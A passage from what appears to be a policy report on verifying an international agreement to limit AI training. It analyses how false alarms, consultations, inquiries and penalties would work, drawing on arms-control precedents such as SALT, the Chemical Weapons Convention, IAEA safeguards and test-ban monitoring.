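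The inquiry therefore needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose half of the variance in a party's readings comes from an error that lasts all year, such as inefficient use of chips. If the secretariat repeats the same measurement, it will clear about 64% of false alarms instead of 95%, and false findings will come every three and a half years. Measuring the energy used by the party's own programs, or sending someone to count the chips, would work much better.

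A confirmed finding is also more likely than an alarm to be real. Under the assumptions that made 41% of alarms real, 93% of findings would be. If only one party in a thousand is cheating, 6.5% of alarms and 56% of findings would be real, so a government that trusts its partners would still have reason to doubt a finding.

Consultation helps most under a collective response. If 20 parties suspend restraint for a year only after a confirmed finding, restraint holds 96% of the time, compared with 58% if they suspend it after every alarm. The threat of suspension also deters cheating worth up to 2.6 quarters of mutual restraint, up from 1.4. This assumes that the inquiry finishes before the next review.

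The parties could also lower the first threshold. At α = 5%, a violation sets off an alarm 91% of the time, and the two stages together catch 82% of violations. But there would be four false alarms a year, and the inquiry would have to clear 99% of them to keep false findings at one every 25 years.

### Steps between a question and a penalty

Baker and colleagues suggest five ways to act on ambiguous evidence about AI compliance, each more drastic than the last. The mildest is a request for clarification, which should bring many innocent causes to light. For example, a party can produce the shipping papers for chips recorded under the wrong country, or show that a storage failure destroyed its certificates. A cheating party will also have an explanation prepared, so an explanation should count only if the secretariat can check it.

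The secretariat then investigates the site, organization or employees under suspicion more closely than it could afford to investigate everyone. It can interview more people, inspect more chips and re-run more of the declared work. If a party has falsified 5% of the portions of work it declared, re-running 20 portions chosen at random would turn up at least one false portion 64% of the time, and re-running 100 would do so 99% of the time. Baker and colleagues add that the trouble of an investigation gives parties a reason to keep careful records. The International Atomic Energy Agency often responds to doubtful figures similarly, by having a nuclear facility's whole inventory taken again.

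If doubts remain, the secretariat can ask for more intrusive access. An automated compliance test would normally report only yes or no, which reveals almost nothing else. With the party's consent, the test could report more, but a few kilobytes might be enough to leak an algorithm or a sample of training data. Copying a large model would take something like terabytes. The party could also let people examine its declarations, beginning with its own employees, who may already have access to them under a whistleblower program. The most intrusive option is for the secretariat's staff to read the code themselves, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge gives up confidentiality.

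In extreme cases the secretariat could demand a precautionary pause, with some or all of the party's AI data centers switched off during the inquiry. While it lasts, the pause rules out violations only in the data centers the party has declared. At α = 1%, each complying party faces a false alarm about once in 25 years, so a one-month pause each time would average just over a day a year. But a month without its AI services could do a country serious damage, and Baker and colleagues reserve this step for emergencies.

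The parties' last option, for cases that never become clear, is a partial penalty or a full penalty applied with some probability. Without it, a state could commit a string of small violations, each too ambiguous to confirm, that add up to a large one. If 30% of real violations ended unresolved and each brought a third of the normal penalty, this would deter violations as much as confirming another 10% of them and applying the full penalty. Complying parties would sometimes be penalized too, so the inquiry has to clear most false alarms rather than leave them unresolved.

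### The US-Soviet commission

Baker and colleagues point to permanent consultative commissions as a help with the mildest step. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1972 under the ABM Treaty, which limited defenses against ballistic missiles. It also dealt with an interim agreement of the same year that limited missile launchers. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) reproduces the commission's rules and the testimony of two of its American commissioners, Sidney Graybeal and Robert Buchheim. (SALT stands for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which produced both agreements.)

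Each of the two governments in the Standing Consultative Commission had a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session or write to the other between sessions. They could discuss possible violations and also "related situations which may be considered ambiguous," so a government could ask a question without making an accusation. Each side decided what information to offer. The rules set no deadline for an answer and provided for no vote or outside judge, so a question stayed open until the side that had raised it was satisfied or gave up.

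Before the United States raised a question, intelligence agencies reported what they had seen, an interagency group studied it, and the president decided whether to take it to Geneva. Graybeal thought much of the commission's value came from its privacy, which let the two sides clear up a doubtful case before outsiders declared the treaty broken.

### Did the commission resolve doubts or shelve them?

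A State Department account printed with the hearing describes eight questions the United States raised and how each ended. In one case, American intelligence noticed new Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design in 1973, which would have broken the interim agreement if they were meant for missiles. Moscow said they were control posts for launching missiles from other silos. Further intelligence supported this, and Washington closed the question in early 1977. Consultation cleared the false alarm, but it took years.

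In early 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling old launchers and, before the United States could complain, admitted that 41 were late. It promised to finish by June 1 and agreed to hold back new missile submarines from sea trials until it had finished. It kept both promises, and the two governments resolved a real violation without a crisis.

Other questions ended without a verdict. The United States suspected that a Soviet air-defense radar was tracking missiles in tests that the ABM Treaty forbade. The Soviets denied it, and soon afterwards the activity stopped. They may have been innocent and stopped to avoid trouble, or they may have already learned what they needed. In the case of the SS-19, a Soviet missile that Washington considered too large, the sides had never agreed on a definition of a heavy missile. They left the question to the next treaty negotiations, which produced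 a definition.

The Soviet Union also raised questions. From 1973, American crews working on missile silos covered the silos with shelters of about 2,700 square feet, which Moscow called deliberate concealment. Washington said the shelters kept out the weather. It cut their size by almost half in 1977, but the Soviets still objected, and in 1979 it stopped using them. If the American explanation was true, a complying state failed for years to clear itself and finally removed the cause of the suspicion. A party to an AI agreement could do the same, for example by changing a legitimate program that the secretariat's software keeps mistaking for training.

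Opinions of this record differed sharply in the 1980s. In 1983 the journalist Pringle wrote in *Reagan's accusations could destroy S.A.L.T. Treaty* that complaints from both sides had been settled with extraordinary success for a decade. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, said that complaints to the commission had brought minimal results and that its records stayed closed to Congress while the main violations went unresolved. The claim about Congress needs some qualification, since the Senate committee had received a classified account of every question by 1979. Dewey's chief example was a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, but this one stood hundreds of miles inland and faced across Soviet territory.

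The two sides were partly judging different periods. The compliance questions raised in the 1970s were mostly minor or ambiguous, and both governments wanted the agreements to last. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, finds that the Reagan administration played down the commission between 1981 and 1985, and that public charges of cheating made useful talks there even harder. By June 1986, Secretary of State George Shultz was saying that American compliance with SALT was over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SALT Compliance 'Over,' Shultz Says*. The 1980s were therefore a poor test of what patient consultation could achieve.

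The critics still had a point about Krasnoyarsk. The dispute was no longer over what the satellites had seen, and Washington could not use private talks to make Moscow tear the radar down. The witnesses who praised the commission in 1979 had run it, and they spoke while the Senate was considering a new treaty that would rely on it. Their record is good evidence that such a body can clear up doubts between governments that want them cleared up. In the two-stage calculation, an inquiry wrongly clears 10% of violations. The record gives no basis for estimating that share, because the commission never had to reach a finding.

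### Inspection on demand

With more than two parties, somebody other than the accuser and the accused can decide a dispute. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that two-party bodies can deadlock, which leaves the complaining state to act alone or withdraw. Multilateral treaties usually handle concerns in stages. Technical staff raise small problems directly with the party, the head of the organization or another state raises larger ones, and an inspection comes last.

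Article IX of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention sets deadlines for consultation. Any party may ask another to explain something doubtful, and the other must answer within ten days. The asking party may also put the question through the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. If that hasn't settled the doubt within 60 days, the asking party can request a special session of all the parties.

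A party can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit by the treaty organization's inspectors to any place in another party's territory. The inspected state can't refuse. The council has 12 hours to stop the visit, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes. Inspectors must get access within 108 hours of reaching the country. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment or limit inspectors to rooms picked at random, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

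The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe was more lenient. UNIDIR explains that a state could refuse a challenge inspection within two hours of learning the site, as long as it gave reasonable assurances that no weapons limited by the treaty were there. That option would appeal to violators as well as to complying states with something else to hide.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable seems closer to what an AI secretariat needs. A government that hid forbidden computation could perhaps wipe records in less than five days, but it would struggle to move thousands of chips in that time.

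### What trade disputes suggest about mistaken retaliation

Economists have modeled similar procedures for trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main set of world trade rules until 1995, a country that suspected a breach could ask for consultations and then for a panel to rule on its complaint. Kovenock and Thursby (1992), in *GATT, Dispute Settlement and Cooperation*, count over 200 disputes, only one of which led to a recommendation to retaliate.

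In two earlier models of trade agreements, a consultation procedure did harm. In Ludema's, the violator has to approve any retaliation against it. In Hungerford's, a country can punish cheating only after it has paid for an investigation. Both rules make punishment milder, so countries keep trade barriers higher than they would without the procedure. If consultation had only this effect, an AI agreement would do better without it.

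Kovenock and Thursby doubted that, because governments cared so much about reforming the procedure. In their own model, countries see trade results that depend partly on chance, and a bad enough result sets off a period of high tariffs, like a price war in Green and Porter's cartel. Countries also sometimes cheat for no strategic reason, which Kovenock and Thursby attribute to a "demon." A complaint can therefore be justified or mistaken, so a panel has something to find out. If the panel rules immediately and correctly, violators still face retaliation but complying countries never do, and cooperation becomes worth more to everybody.

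The models differ on whether a procedure only slows retaliation or also distinguishes real violations from apparent ones. The result of the two-stage calculation also depends on this. Kovenock and Thursby warn that slow or erratic panels would reduce the benefit, and could reverse it if countries that respected the procedure could not punish real violators.

Their model also shows when a country will stop waiting for the panel. It assumes that breaking an explicit agreement harms a country, for example through embarrassment, even if nobody retaliates. A country considering retaliation without permission weighs this harm against what it loses while the panel deliberates. If the harm occurs only once, a long enough wait makes the country act alone. It may also start the procedure and give up later, if a ruling looks less likely the longer the case lasts. The paper lists ten cases of American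 trade retaliation between 1974 and 1989. In five of them, the United States never filed a complaint. In most of the others, it retaliated before the procedure had finished or after the European Community had blocked the panel's report.

Kovenock and Thursby found that this ability to act alone can help cooperation when the official procedure is slow. An AI agreement could let parties respond individually once an inquiry has missed its deadline. But the model has only two countries, so it leaves out the danger that in a large group one impatient government restarts the race for all.

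### Delay

Delay is the most serious objection to consultation. In Kovenock and Thursby's model it helps the violator twice, because the penalty comes later and the gains from cheating last longer. (They note that delay doesn't always hurt, citing the work of Pearce and colleagues on late reporting.)

In the running example, if an inquiry took no time, a targeted penalty would have to be about 1.5 times the gain from a quarter of cheating to deter it. If the inquiry took three months, the state kept cheating until it ended, and the penalty didn't grow in the meantime, the penalty would have to be 2.6 times the gain. The single strict threshold of 3.29 requires the same penalty, so the delay would cancel the whole advantage in deterrence. With a one-month inquiry, the penalty would have to be about 1.9 times the gain.

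The length of a training run also limits how long consultation can take. The first quarterly review during a 4.5-month run may leave only six weeks before the run ends. The US-Soviet commission would have been much too slow. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), one session closed on October 29, 1975, and the next opened on March 29, 1976. A question that came up in between could have waited up to five months unless one side called a special session.

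A deadline of days for the first answer and weeks for the whole inquiry would prevent much of the delay. Pausing only the suspected data center would also stop the violator from gaining in the meantime, and would be far less disruptive than shutting down a whole country's AI. Neither measure helps if the run is in a hidden data center, because the secretariat can't pause a data center it hasn't found.

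### Secrets

An inquiry can expose secrets on both sides. The accused may have to show its code or laboratories, and the accuser may have to show how it got its information. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how hard it is to separate checking from spying. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that American and Soviet aircraft be free to photograph each other's territory. The flights would have eased fears of a surprise attack, but they would also have given American bombers the accurate target information they lacked, and the Soviet Union refused.

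The same worry has stood in the way of inspections for biological weapons. *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2007) says that some people in business and defense feared that inspectors would learn commercial or military secrets. An AI laboratory has more reason to worry, because anyone who obtains a model's parameters can run the model, while copying a factory's process from a visit takes some effort.

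A state might even prefer being wrongly accused and penalized to opening its best laboratory. A refusal to cooperate would then be weaker evidence of guilt than it appears. The graded access that Baker and colleagues suggest should help, since most false alarms would end before anyone asked to see code. The secretariat could also choose inspectors from states without competing laboratories.

Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating. Each complaint would reduce that uncertainty a little, and a violator that learns which evidence gave it away can hide such evidence better next time. Still, Graybeal knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had kept Washington from raising a question. In an AI agreement, most of the evidence would come from meters and records that both sides already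 know about, so this problem would mainly arise with intelligence reports.

### Caseloads and complaints made to harass

The number of inquiries grows in proportion to membership, but 20 complying parties would need only 0.8 a year, which any secretariat could manage. The number depends far more on how many tests can start an inquiry. If each of the six verification layers could start one on its own, 20 parties would have 4.8 a year. If every state could demand an inquiry based on its own separate judgment, there would be about 15.

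A busy secretariat would probably make more mistakes. If the extra work cut the share of false alarms it cleared from 95% to 80%, those 4.8 inquiries would lead to nearly one false finding a year. The secretariat might also spend its time on the wrong inquiries. Graybeal complained that American intelligence was checking every detail of Soviet launch sites that were already almost completely dismantled, when it had more pressing questions.

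States could deliberately add to the secretariat's caseload. If each of 20 parties filed one complaint a year to embarrass a rival or inspect its laboratories, the secretariat would have 25 times as many cases as its own alarms produce. Treaties have dealt with this mainly through quotas. Under the 1986 Stockholm agreement on military exercises in Europe, no state had to accept more than three inspections a year. The European forces treaty also allowed a state no more than five inspections a year of a member of its own alliance, which presumably kept allies from using up each other's quotas with friendly visits.

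The secretariat could apply quotas only to complaints from states and leave its own alarms unlimited, so that a violator isn't safe once its quota is used up. It could also charge states for inquiries that turn out to be baseless, although a poor state with honest doubts might then keep quiet.

### Friendly states that block a finding

If governments vote on whether an inquiry has confirmed a violation, they may protect their allies. In a 20-member agreement where a finding required two-thirds of all members, it would need 14 votes. A state with six reliable allies could therefore block any finding against it, however strong the evidence. All of its violations would be wrongly cleared, so its detection probability after consultation would be zero. The United States and China, the parties whose violations matter most, are also the most likely to have six allies.

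The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it harder for an accused state's friends to block an inspection than to block a finding. Stopping a challenge inspection takes the votes of 31 of the council's 41 members. But a council decision on a matter of substance needs 28 votes, two-thirds of all members, so 14 states can block one. The council may therefore fail to rule on whether there was a violation even after inspectors have established the facts.

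An AI agreement could require the secretariat to send its factual report to every party, whatever the result of the vote. A blocked finding would still prevent a joint response, but each government could decide for itself whether to stop selling chips to the suspect. Some would stop, though the suspect's friends would probably keep supplying it.

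## False alarms in existing many-party treaties

Arms control treaties with far more than 20 parties have been in force for decades, so we can check the arithmetic against their record. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states don't divert material to weapons. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 field checks across 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Suppose it judged each state once a quarter, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time. At least one complying state would set off an alarm in 85% of quarters, and there would be seven or eight false alarms a year. If each alarm led every state to suspend its commitments for a year, the commitments would hold only 23% of the time.

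Nothing like this has happened. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most of these inspections serve, has been in force continuously since 1970. Its best-known disputes, over Iraq, North Korea and Iran, were about suspected concealment, not chance measurement errors. Either the inspectors get far fewer false alarms than the formula implies, or they deal with them quietly.

### How the IAEA looks for missing material

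The agency's statistical tests mainly concern plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas. For each accounting period the operator works out a material balance, which Burr and colleagues define as

material balance = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If nothing has gone missing and every measurement is exact, the balance is zero. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and counts 206 kg at the end. The balance is 4 kg. If the combined measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 kg, 4 kg is 1.6 standard deviations from zero, which is easily explained by chance. A balance of 8 kg would be 3.2 standard deviations out and would set off an alarm. (The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity," roughly what a first bomb would take.)

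The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes limits of two or three standard deviations on either side of zero, depending on the false-alarm probability the agency wants. It gives 1% as an example, the same figure as in this report's standard case. The agency sets the probability before running the tests and keeps it low so that it has fewer false anomalies to investigate.

These statistics don't apply to an ordinary power reactor, because its fuel comes in whole assemblies that inspectors can count. Counting chips would be like counting fuel assemblies, while estimating their computation from power readings would be more like weighing plutonium in solution. An AI secretariat would therefore have fewer chance alarms if it relied more on inventories, although an inventory doesn't show what the chips were used for.

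An operator could also take material and falsify the books, so inspectors re-measure a random sample of the declared items. If a plant has N similar items and a violator would have to tamper with D of them to get a significant quantity, the IAEA samples

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

items, where β is the chance of missing the violation that it is willing to accept. Take 200 containers with 0.8 kg of plutonium each, so that a violator would have to empty ten. Inspectors need to check 42 containers for a 90% chance of picking at least one empty one, 14 for a 50% chance and only five for a 20% chance. These are the agency's usual high, medium and low levels. By that standard, a detection probability of 41% per review in an AI agreement of 20 parties doesn't look unusually weak.

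### How many chance alarms to expect

In 2023 the IAEA had 17 conversion plants, 40 fuel fabrication plants, 11 reprocessing plants and 20 enrichment plants under safeguards, 88 in all. It routinely evaluates the material balance of every bulk plant that holds or processes more than one significant quantity, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Each evaluation can test up to five kinds of figure, including the operator's balance, differences between what one plant shipped and another received, and a balance based on the inspectors' own measurements.

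The table assumes one evaluation per plant per year and shows the average number of chance alarms.

| Alarm limit, either side of zero | False-alarm rate per test | Alarms a year, one test per plant | Alarms a year, five tests per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4.6% | 4.0 | 20 |
| 2.6 standard deviations | 1% | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 0.2 | 1.2 |

At a 1% rate, the agency would get 9 to 44 chance alarms in ten years. About half would show a gain of material rather than a loss, which suggests bad bookkeeping more than theft. The actual number of tests is probably higher, because a large plant may have several accounting areas and inspectors compare many individual items. The five figures also overlap. The inspectors' balance, for example, is the operator's balance minus the estimated difference between the two sets of measurements, so several alarms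 would often have the same cause.

Other checks add to the total. Xinhua reports that the agency verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025. If one seal in a thousand broke by accident (an invented figure), the agency would have about 24 cases a year to explain from seals alone.

Contaminated samples are another possible source of false alarms. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can identify a single particle of uranium, so a speck from an inspector's sleeve could falsely incriminate a state. The IAEA packs its sampling kits in a clean room and has inspectors work in pairs, with only one touching the cloth. Inspectors also swipe their own hands and clothing before they enter, for comparison. These precautions lower α without making real violations harder to find.

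### Open questions in the annual statements

The IAEA's public statements give conclusions about whole states. For 2024, it reported applying safeguards in 190 states and reaching a conclusion for 175. For 75, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others that had accepted the same wide access, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material or activities.

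The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the figures for 2025 as 75 and 63. States still under evaluation have not been accused of anything, and many of them probably have little to hide. The category lets the agency leave a question open for years without finding against anyone. A secretariat that could only announce "alarm" or "no alarm" every quarter couldn't do this.

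The 15 states without a conclusion in 2024 weren't under suspicion either. They have little or no nuclear material, and old versions of their agreements exempt them from most reporting and inspection, so the agency decided it couldn't draw a conclusion about them.

Iran is the most serious open case. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places it visited in 2019 and 2020. Its director general says that Iran cleaned up the sites and either did not answer the agency's questions or gave answers that weren't technically credible. In February 2026 Iran wrote that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable," according to the IAEA (2026). As of that November, Iran had still not let inspectors into one enrichment plant or shown them its design plans, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant,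 its report says* (2026). According to the EU's statement, the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian sites.

None of this looks like a chance alarm, since better statistics would not settle a dispute about access. In the older case of Syria, the agency was restoring inspections in October 2025 to clear up questions about past nuclear work, according to Global Issues' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025).

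### Sorting earthquakes from nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network already operates. By August 2025 it had 220 certified stations to detect vibrations in the ground, the sea and the air. Computers in Vienna combine detections from different stations into a list of possible events. Ali and Alamneh note that the computers link unrelated signals and miss real events. Analysts then review the list. They reject what Wang, in a presentation on the process, calls "bogus events," correct the others and add the ones the computers missed.

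A further rule limits the published bulletin to events that enough of the main stations recorded clearly. From 2000 to 2024, analysts accepted about 1.02 million events and the bulletin included 815,005 of them, or about four-fifths. Most of the rest may have been real but poorly recorded.

The bulletin still contains 34,000 to 39,000 events in a normal year, with 34,849 in 2024. An automatic screening program then sorts them. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, give the usual proportions:

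| Result of screening | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Natural or otherwise not nuclear | 32% |
| Below magnitude 3.5, so not screened | 35% |
| Too little data to decide | 19% |
| Screened without being ruled out | 14% |

The program rules out events with features that an underground test is unlikely to have. A very deep event, for example, can't be a test, because nobody can put a bomb that far down. The 14% it can't rule out come to about 5,000 events a year. Governments don't treat them as alarms. If analysts mistook one in 10,000 of them for a test, there would be a false accusation about every two years.

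The treaty's members have had to choose between the two kinds of error here too. The program can calculate one more measure, which compares two types of wave from nearby events. It stores the result but doesn't use it, because a treaty working group found that it raised the risk of screening out a real explosion. The parties accepted more harmless events on the list so that a real explosion would be more likely to stay on it.

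Most governments prefer to sort the events themselves. Villagrán and colleagues count 117 subscriptions to the full bulletin but only 15 to the version without the ruled-out events. Governments also make the final judgment, since the treaty does not let the data center declare that a test has taken place. In 2023, for instance, Belgium's specialists reviewed 463 readings from stations that sample the air for radioactive particles. According to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Summary of activities in 2023*, most of the detections the data center had flagged were irrelevant, and none of the rest clearly pointed to a nuclear explosion.

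### The Kara Sea event of 1997

One event did reach the newspapers. On August 16, 1997, less than a year after the test ban opened for signature, seismometers recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. American officials already knew of unusual activity at the site and suspected a test, and their suspicion leaked to the press within two weeks. Russia said the tremor was an earthquake.

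Seismologists who worked out the location more carefully placed the event under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometers from the test site. They also found that a smaller tremor had followed in the same area a few hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. By November, after a panel of outside experts had examined the case, the CIA had accepted that the event was not a nuclear explosion.

Requiring two kinds of evidence should protect a complying party, but it didn't here because the activity at the site and the tremor had separate innocent explanations and happened to coincide. When analysts watch many places for many years, some such coincidences are bound to occur.

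Washington questioned Moscow, which denied conducting a test, and no state resumed testing because of the dispute. The data that cleared Russia came largely from stations whose records outside scientists could examine. In an AI agreement most of the evidence would be confidential, so independent experts could do much less to correct a government's mistake. Clearing Russia also took over two months, about half the length of the 4.5-month training run considered earlier.

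### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban negotiators of 1963 faced the same problem with much worse instruments, and they never agreed on how many inspections to allow each year. The United States had come down from about 20 in 1960 to seven, while the Soviet Union offered three in both years. Khrushchev believed that American negotiators had told him three would be enough.

The two sides were arguing about how to divide the burden of ambiguous events. Suppose there were 50 such events a year and inspectors chose among them at random. One secret test would have a 6% chance of being inspected under the Soviet offer of three inspections a year and a 14% chance under the American offer of seven. For a series of five tests, the chance of inspecting at least one would be 28% or 55%. If the Soviet Union never tested, it would have let foreigners into its territory three or seven times a year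 only to inspect the sites of earthquakes. Moscow was concerned about false alarms because it regarded the visits as an opening for spies, while Washington was concerned about missed tests.

One advantage of a quota over a procedure that starts with an alarm is that nobody has to accuse anybody. An inspection is routine even when the inspectors pick the most suspicious event on the list. An AI agreement could also give each party a fixed number of inspections a year to use on whatever the power readings left unexplained.

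The two governments left underground tests out of the final 1963 treaty, which removed the ambiguous cases and therefore the need for inspections. It also allowed underground testing to continue for decades. The equivalent for AI would be to limit only training runs so large that honest errors could hardly be mistaken for them.

### Why so few alarms became crises

Technical screening under the test ban removes nearly all suspicion before it reaches diplomats, and some of this would carry over to AI. The secretariat could rule out a data center that lacks the fast connections between chips that large training runs need, much as seismologists rule out deep earthquakes. But seismologists study a natural process that changes little from year to year, and they have hundreds of thousands of past events to learn from. AI developers change their methods constantly, and a violator would try to disguise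 training. In its first years, an AI screening program would probably leave a much larger share of cases undecided.

Most countries under nuclear safeguards have little to monitor, which limits the number of chance alarms. By the IAEA's count for mid-2025, 99 of the 191 states had agreements designed for countries with minimal nuclear material, including 13 on the old text. Chance alarms depend on the number of tests, not the number of members, and most tests come from 88 plants. Small AI hosts should likewise add few chance alarms, as long as the alarm threshold reflects how much computation would be dangerous. An agreement of 20 parties would benefit less than a treaty with 191, though, because its members would mostly be countries with many chips.

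The agency also uses a common rule to decide how much effort to devote to each state. It estimates how long the state would need to obtain material for a weapon and sets higher detection goals for faster routes, such as those that take two years or less. The rule is based on technical capabilities instead of intentions, which makes it easier to defend to the states it singles out. An AI secretariat could set its detection goals the same way, based on how long a state would need to complete a forbidden run.

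Even well-publicized suspicions haven't brought the treaties down, because the response is directed only at the suspected state. A finding against Iran, for example, doesn't release other members from their commitments. The IAEA can refer a state to the UN Security Council, which can order it to comply, while the other members continue to keep theirs. This approach would carry over well to AI hosts, but not to the United States and China, which can both veto any Security Council resolution.

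The safeguards record is weak evidence about the states with the most to gain from a secret AI program, because they would be in the position of the states that the nuclear system largely exempts. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as having nuclear weapons submit only the facilities they choose to offer, and in 2023 these made up 10 of the 724 under safeguards. The experience of Washington and Moscow, which took their doubts about each other to a private commission, is a closer guide.

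Political reluctance to accuse is the hardest explanation to measure. States have been able to demand challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 and appear never to have done so, though some must have doubted another state's compliance. An accusation strains relations, may reveal intelligence and is embarrassing if it proves wrong. The same would be true under an AI agreement. But reluctance to accuse protects states that violate a treaty as well as those that comply. It could also disappear quickly if a government feared that a rival was months from a decisive lead in AI, a fear that a small chemical stockpile does not produce.

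### Violations that nobody noticed

Few alarms could also mean that inspectors missed real violations, and they certainly missed some. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had built a large secret weapons program, partly near the sites the IAEA was visiting. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, concluded that finding undeclared facilities was probably more important than improving checks on declared ones.

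It also doubted that material accounting could reliably detect a yearly loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium, about 8 kg, from a plant that processes much more than 100 tons of spent fuel a year. Spent fuel is roughly 1% plutonium, so 100 tons contain about 1,000 kg. If the errors in the yearly balance have a standard deviation of 1% of that, or 10 kg, a loss of 8 kg shifts the balance by only 0.8 standard deviations. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would detect it about 6% of the time. The study acknowledged that cameras, seals and checks on a plant's design make diversion harder, but said that the effect is hard to measure.

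These failures are a serious criticism of the treaties, but they don't explain why there have been so few spurious crises. Large measurement errors at a reprocessing plant lower the detection probability but leave the false-alarm rate at 1%. Inspectors had no readings from Iraq's hidden sites, so no alarm threshold would have caught them. Only a very high threshold, or governments unwilling to act on what they saw, would reduce both false alarms and detections. Governments' reluctance to ask for challenge inspections suggests that this unwillingness exists to some extent.

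The test-ban network has a similar blind spot. A very small test, or a larger one muffled by a cavern, could fall among the 35% of events that the screening program doesn't consider. At larger sizes, however, the network has been tried on real tests. North Korea, which never signed the treaty, announced six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the network recorded all of them. An AI secretariat could arrange its own trials by having a willing party run an undeclared training program without telling the analysts when or where. Such trials would measure d directly, which a long record without alarms cannot do.
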